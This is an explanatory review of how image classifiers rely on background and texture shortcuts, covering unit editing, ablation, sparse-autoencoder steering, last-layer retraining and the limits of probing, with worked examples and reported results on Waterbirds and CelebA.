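A pasted igloo is easy to spot, and it may mislead a network partly because it looks out of place. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, made subtler changes with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They started from a real photograph and adjusted the generator's inputs to increase

activation of the unit − λ · (change to the object)

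The second term discourages changes to the labelled object, so most of the change has to happen in the background. To lower the unit's activation, they reversed the sign of the first term.

They applied this to units that Singla and Feizi's workers had judged spurious. Raising one unit for "fiddler crab" made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. Doing the same to a "prairie chicken" unit added or removed dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the network's confidence in the class changed greatly.

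Augustin and colleagues also measured how much of a unit's activity lay outside the object in the edited pictures:

| Class | Workers' judgement of the unit | Activity outside the object |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab | spurious | 86% |
| American alligator | spurious | 83% |
| Prairie chicken | spurious | 82% |
| Great white shark | spurious | 77% |
| Fiddler crab | core | 50% |
| Prairie chicken | core | 44% |
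| Koala | core | 33% |
| Leonberg (a dog breed) | core | 31% |

The procedure inflates all of these percentages because it mostly changes the background. The gap between the two groups still supports the workers' judgements, though eight units is a small sample.

A further experiment shows that a background cue can be enough without the object. Augustin and colleagues edited pictures of a fireboat and an alligator to increase activation along a direction that combines several units used for "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and no shark appeared, but the network classified the images as "great white shark".

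The edits show that sand affects the answer and that it activates the fiddler-crab unit. But sand may also activate other units, and without ablation the edits can't show how much of the effect passes through this one.

### Removing background features

If a few units carry the background shortcut, removing them should make a classifier more accurate on objects in unusual places. Researchers often test this on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Researchers usually measure accuracy on the worst group, which is the combination of bird and background, out of four, where the classifier is least accurate.

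In 2023, Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, tried it with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each mistake, they calculated a small change to the unit activations that would correct the answer, then ranked the units that these corrections involved most often. After looking at generated pictures for 30 of the 2,048 units, they picked six that responded to water or forest. They adjusted the readout to keep this ratio close to 1 for those units:

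p / p′ = (probability of the class) / (probability of the class with the unit set to zero)

Unlike the importance formula, this ratio takes the other classes into account. If a unit adds the same amount to every score, the ratio is exactly 1.

Editing six units raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.0% to 68.4% and lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 91.4%. With a different rule for choosing when to stop training, the worst group reached 72.4%. Another method, which used extra images of concepts, reached 83.6%, so the edit removed only a small part of the problem.

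The results varied more in a set of artificial tests. When every training photograph of a bird included sand, the edit raised accuracy on birds without sand from 58.5% to about 78%. When every training photograph of a dog included water, accuracy on dogs without water rose only from 39.2% to about 42%.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed directions instead of units. They trained sparse autoencoders with 49,152 directions on each layer of CLIP's image network. To find the background directions, they compared each one's average activation on photographs with water and with land, and selected those for which

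(average with water) − (average with land) > τ

They then set the selected directions to zero. They chose the threshold τ on separate photographs, looking for the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. They applied the same method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to identify gender and the spurious feature was blond hair. These are the results for the best layer in each case:

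| Collection | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 92.8% | 93.6% |

On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy remained far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the background still usually outweighed the bird. When Joseph and colleagues let the other groups lose up to 4 points, the worst group reached 36.6%. The CelebA gain is also less solid than it looks, because it seems to come from six portraits. All the worst-group scores there are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that the group has 180 portraits.

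Ablating ordinary units in the same way left both Waterbirds scores unchanged in all twelve layers. Joseph and colleagues attribute this to the units being polysemantic, so that removing the background also removes other things. But if every ablation did more harm than good on the validation photographs, the selection rule would favour a threshold that removes no units, so the unchanged scores don't show that ablating them had no effect.

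The method worked better against written words. CLIP may label a photograph "tiger" if someone has written that word across it. Setting 495 directions to zero raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures (from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%) and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. Writing may be easier to isolate than scenery because it looks much the same whatever the object is.

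Removing a background feature at one point in the network may also leave the same information elsewhere. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly help encode the spurious feature, and later ones mostly lose information about the core features. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that image classifiers can keep using a visual cue after its removal. By a certain point in processing, the cue's effect on the answer no longer depends on the place it came from.

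*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) describes an edit that removes a shortcut with adjustable strength. On one dataset, small edits improved accuracy on every class, but after very strong edits a different group had the lowest accuracy, and eventually the classifier was ruined.

Most of these methods also need someone to name the shortcut or mark which photographs contain it. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) avoids such marks by searching a network's activations for features that make its predictions unreliable, then retraining the network to ignore them. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives each unit two scores. One measures how much the unit affects the decision between real and fake, and the other how strongly it responds to the particular method that produced the fake. While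 the detector is in use, the method suppresses units that score high on both. A similar pair of scores could separate a water unit that affects the decision between kinds of bird from one that only responds to water.

Training can also discourage shortcuts. Singla and colleagues used their core masks to add noise outside the object during part of training, and they penalised the network if small changes there affected its error. Accuracy with noise outside the core region rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 75%. They did not try to eliminate spurious features altogether, because these are sometimes the best evidence available. In a photograph of a burning match, for example, the flame can be bright enough to hide the matchstick.

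## How can a network hold object information and not decide by it?

A unit in the last layer before the readout affects a class score only through its weight for that class. A network can therefore detect an object perfectly and still give more weight to something else.

### A cow on sand

Suppose a classifier chooses between "cow" and "camel" and has four units that never make a mistake. They detect a cow's head, grass, a camel's hump and sand. Each unit has an activation of 2 if its feature is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. The readout is

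S(cow) = 1 · head + 3 · grass

S(camel) = 1 · hump + 3 · sand

| Photograph | Unit removed | Score for "cow" | Score for "camel" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | none | 8 | 0 | cow |
| Cow on grass | head | 6 | 0 | cow |
| Cow on grass | grass | 2 | 0 | cow |
| Cow on sand | none | 2 | 6 | camel |
| Cow on sand | head | 0 | 6 | camel |
| Cow on sand | sand | 2 | 0 | cow |

On grass, either cue is enough for the right answer. As Leavitt and Morcos warned, ablating one unit at a time can therefore make both look unimportant, even though removing both leaves a tie at 0. The answers on grass also don't reveal the failure on sand, where the cues conflict and the sand unit adds three times as much to "camel" as the head unit adds to "cow".

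If we swap the weights, giving the head and hump units a weight of 3 and the grass and sand units a weight of 1, the cow on sand gets 6 for "cow" and 2 for "camel". No unit has changed, so dissection couldn't detect the difference.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't distinguish the two readouts either. Both score a cow on grass 8 to 0 for "cow" and a camel on sand 8 to 0 for "camel". If the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing in them favours the animal over the background. Even if 1% of the cows stood on sand, the readout that favours backgrounds would still get 99% of cows right.

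### Shape information in texture-biased networks

Trained networks do contain object information that their answers don't reflect. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, took an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and froze all their weights. They then trained a decoder, a separate linear classifier that receives one layer's activations, to name either the shape or the texture category of cue-conflict images. With 16 categories, guessing gives 6.25%. These are the results for the last convolutional layer, next to the networks' own answers:

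| Network | Shape, decoder | Texture, decoder | Shape, network's answer | Texture, network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

When AlexNet's answer matched either the shape or the texture in a cue-conflict image, it usually matched the texture. Yet a decoder could identify shape from its convolutional layers more accurately than texture. Unlike the networks, the decoders were trained on cue-conflict images, so some of the gap between the decoders' results and the networks' answers comes from that training.

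The readout weights can't explain the whole gap either, because some shape information is lost before it reaches the readout. Decoding accuracy for shape fell through AlexNet's later layers, where Islam and colleagues also found that shape's share fell. In ResNet-50, decoding accuracy fell when the network averaged each activation map into a single number.

The training images strongly affect which cue a network uses. Standard training uses random crops of each photograph, which often cut off part of the object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, added colour distortion, blur and noise, and trained for longer, a ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

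### Features that training suppresses

A network may also fail to keep a useful feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with artificial pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. This let them control exactly how well each feature predicted the label.

Decoders could recover all three features from untrained networks, colour most accurately and texture least. Training a network to name one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect. It made the other two harder to decode, though decoders still did better than chance.

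When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks mainly learned one of them. They favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily each feature could be decoded before training. In AlexNet, training even made shape harder to decode, although shape predicted the label perfectly. Most tests of ImageNet networks find a preference for texture over shape instead, so the preference seems to depend on how easy each cue is to extract from the particular images.

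An easy cue can also displace a more reliable one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string contained a cue that a single linear layer can read, and the other half contained one that requires an exclusive-or calculation, which a single linear layer can't do. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard cue could be decoded reliably only from networks that used it, and more complex decoders hardly did better. Changing the readout of a network that doesn't use the hard cue would not help, because the layers before the readout have not extracted that cue.

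### Changing only the readout

If real networks work like the toy example, changing only the readout weights can make a network decide by the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training photographs.

They first trained ResNet-50s on versions of the collection with different degrees of matching, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against plain grey. The figures are accuracies on the worst group:

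| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored far below chance on its worst group, but it recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It was still using its original readout, so that readout must have given the bird some weight. Similarly, in the toy example, a cow on plain grey would win by 2 to 0.

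Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the network's score for each photograph with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the bird and the background added up to roughly the score for the whole photograph. The network therefore handled the bird and the background almost independently and summed the evidence, much like the readout with the cow and the sand.

The object can also mislead a network trained to name the background. When the researchers trained a network on this task, its accuracy on the worst group was 77.4% with birds in the picture and 93.1% without them.

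Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the usual way, then replaced only its readout. They froze the rest of the network and fitted the new readout on a small set of other photographs, with equal numbers from every combination of label and spurious cue. They used the same method on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Blond men make up only 1% of those portraits.

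| Collection | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set, where the shortcut usually works, so relying less on the shortcut lowers it by a few points. A leading method that trains the whole network and uses group labels for every training photograph reached 91.4% and 88.9% accuracy on the worst groups. Retraining only the readout did about as well.

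All of these networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there rather than from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new readout could still recover the bottom half well if it showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. When the halves disagreed in 1% of the training pictures, a new readout recovered all three kinds of image well.

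A control experiment weakens the result for perfect agreement. The researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted new readouts for the bottom half. These reached 92.5% accuracy for digits and 92.1% for clothing. The network trained on both halves did about as well on clothing but reached 99% on digits, so it had learned something extra about the bottom digits.

### Why the background gets more weight

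The balance of the training photographs accounts for much of the problem. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of small groups to large ones in both network training and readout retraining. Retraining generally helped only if the new photographs were better balanced than the originals. On Waterbirds, a retrained readout had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained with the same balance. So retraining does little to remove a shortcut unless the new data contradict it.

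The scale of the activations also affects which information a network decides by. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a readout tends to favour directions in which the activations vary a lot. This is because training tends towards small weights, and a large activation needs only a small weight to produce a high score.

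Suppose an object unit takes the values 1 and −1 for two classes, and a background unit takes the values 5 and −5. The readout has to give a score of at least 1 for the first class:

w(object) · 1 + w · 5 ≥ 1

The weights with the smallest sum of squares are 1/26 for the object unit and 5/26 for the background unit. The background unit then contributes 25/26 of the score, or 96%, although both units predict the class perfectly.

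Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. When Holstege and colleagues whitened the activations of a frozen ResNet-50 before fitting the readout, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 points. They needed no background labels. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but it made no clear difference on a collection of sentence pairs. The method assumes that the features that vary most are the spurious ones, which won't always be true.

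*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows, for a simplified model of training, that a network learns a spurious feature faster than the core feature when the spurious feature is common and strong. The spurious feature therefore dominates the network's predictions early in training.

### What a new readout can't fix

The toy example fits backgrounds better than texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the readout of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random styles. The share of shape answers on cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on such photographs. Retraining the readout also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. It produced only about a fifth of the increase in shape answers that came from training the whole network, so most of the preference for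 texture seems to come from the earlier layers.

Even when two objects are separate, a new readout can't distinguish them if a single unit responds to both. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

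Le and colleagues looked at activation maps of individual units. Some units responded only to the lesion, and the new readout gave high weights to such units. It gave zero weight to units that responded to the patch or other irrelevant areas. A third kind responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. The new readout kept some of these mixed units. It set 96% of all weights to zero, but this doesn't mean that 96% of the units were spurious, because the original method includes a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.

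Chew and Wang (*Deep Attention Reweighting*, 2026) trace much of the mixing to the step that averages each activation map into one number. If a unit's map adds up to 6 over a bird and 4 over the water around it, the readout receives only the combined value, so any weight it applies to the evidence from the bird also applies to the evidence from the water.

They measured this mixing in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures with a digit in one half, as the spurious cue, and an object in the other. They exchanged each half for one from another picture and recorded how much the output changed:

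core share = (change from exchanging the object) / (change from exchanging the object + change from exchanging the digit)

Many units had a core share near 50%, but individual positions in their maps were often close to 0% or 100%. The two cues stayed separate in the map until averaging merged them. The core share of the network's answers was 69.9% before retraining and 81.6% with a new readout. It reached 95.2% when Chew and Wang also replaced the plain average with a trained weighting of positions that adapts to each picture. A network trained without the misleading correlation had a core share of 95.6%.

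The gains in accuracy were smaller. In networks that weren't first trained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 67.4% with ordinary training, 73.3% with a new readout, and 74.6% with the new weighting as well. The new readout added only 6 points, compared with 18 for the ResNet-50 that was first trained on ImageNet, which suggests that this earlier training supplied much of the information about birds. But the networks also differed in size and training procedure, so the comparison is rough.

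### Decodable information may go unused

A decoder's success shows only that the information is available. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information may just be left over from earlier processing.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a language network can hold information that does not help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Decoders could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, about as well as when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word representations the networks started with. When networks trained on the ordinary task started with random representations instead, decoding accuracy was only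 60–63%. Similarly, ImageNet training could leave bird information in a Waterbirds network.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing a decodable property from a network's activations and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. In the language model it examined, high decoding accuracy did not mean that the model used the property.

In vision networks, a decoder can also find information that doesn't affect the answer and miss activity that does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied activations from one picture into another. In the final layers, decoders could read the total count from the patches with shapes in more than 90% of cases, but copying those patches didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the count was harder to decode, yet copying a single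 patch could switch the answer to the other picture's count.

If a decoder fails to find object information, that also doesn't prove the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear decoder may be too limited to extract it.

A network may not use information that can be decoded from it, which limits what the decoding results for shape and for the pictures with digits can show. This objection applies less to the test of birds on grey backgrounds, because there the network classified the birds correctly with its original readout.

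### Four ways to coexist

An object unit and a classifier that follows texture or background can exist in the same network for at least four reasons. Take a unit that dissection has labelled "cow", in a classifier that also has a "barn" class:

- The unit may respond to the cow's hide, in which case a network that relies on the unit relies on texture.
- It may respond to the cow's shape but have little weight for any class.
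- It may have a substantial weight but be one of several redundant cues, so that other cues decide the answer when they conflict with it.
- It may detect cows and mainly support "barn", because cows often stand in front of barns. The cow is then part of the background.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Unit's response to a cow with brick texture | Ablation, cow on grass | Ablation, cow on plain grey | Ablation, barn with cows |
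|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to hide | weak | depends on its weight | depends on its weight | depends on its weight |
| Little weight | strong | hardly any effect | hardly any effect | hardly any effect |
| Redundant cue | strong | "cow" score falls, answer stays | answer may change | little effect on "barn" |
| Another class's background | strong | little effect on "cow" | little effect on "cow" | "barn" score falls |

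The brick-textured cow identifies a unit that needs hide, and a cowhide rug provides a further check.

The experimenter has to record scores as well as answers to tell a redundant unit from one with little weight. In the toy example, removing the head unit lowers the score for a cow on grass from 8 to 6 without changing the answer. If the head unit's weight were 0.1, the score would fall by only 0.2. A plain grey background removes the grass but leaves the cow's legs, tail and hide, so the experimenter may have to cover those too before the answer changes.

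For the barn, the experimenter should also edit the cows out of the photograph. If the score for "barn" drops, and ablating the unit removes most of that drop, then the cows affect the answer largely through this unit.

More than one explanation can apply to the same unit. A unit that responds to cowhide may also be redundant, and a mixed unit may respond to both the cow and the grass. If the cow dominates the activation map for a cow on grass, the map could fail to show the response to grass, so the experimenter should also test the unit on an empty pasture.
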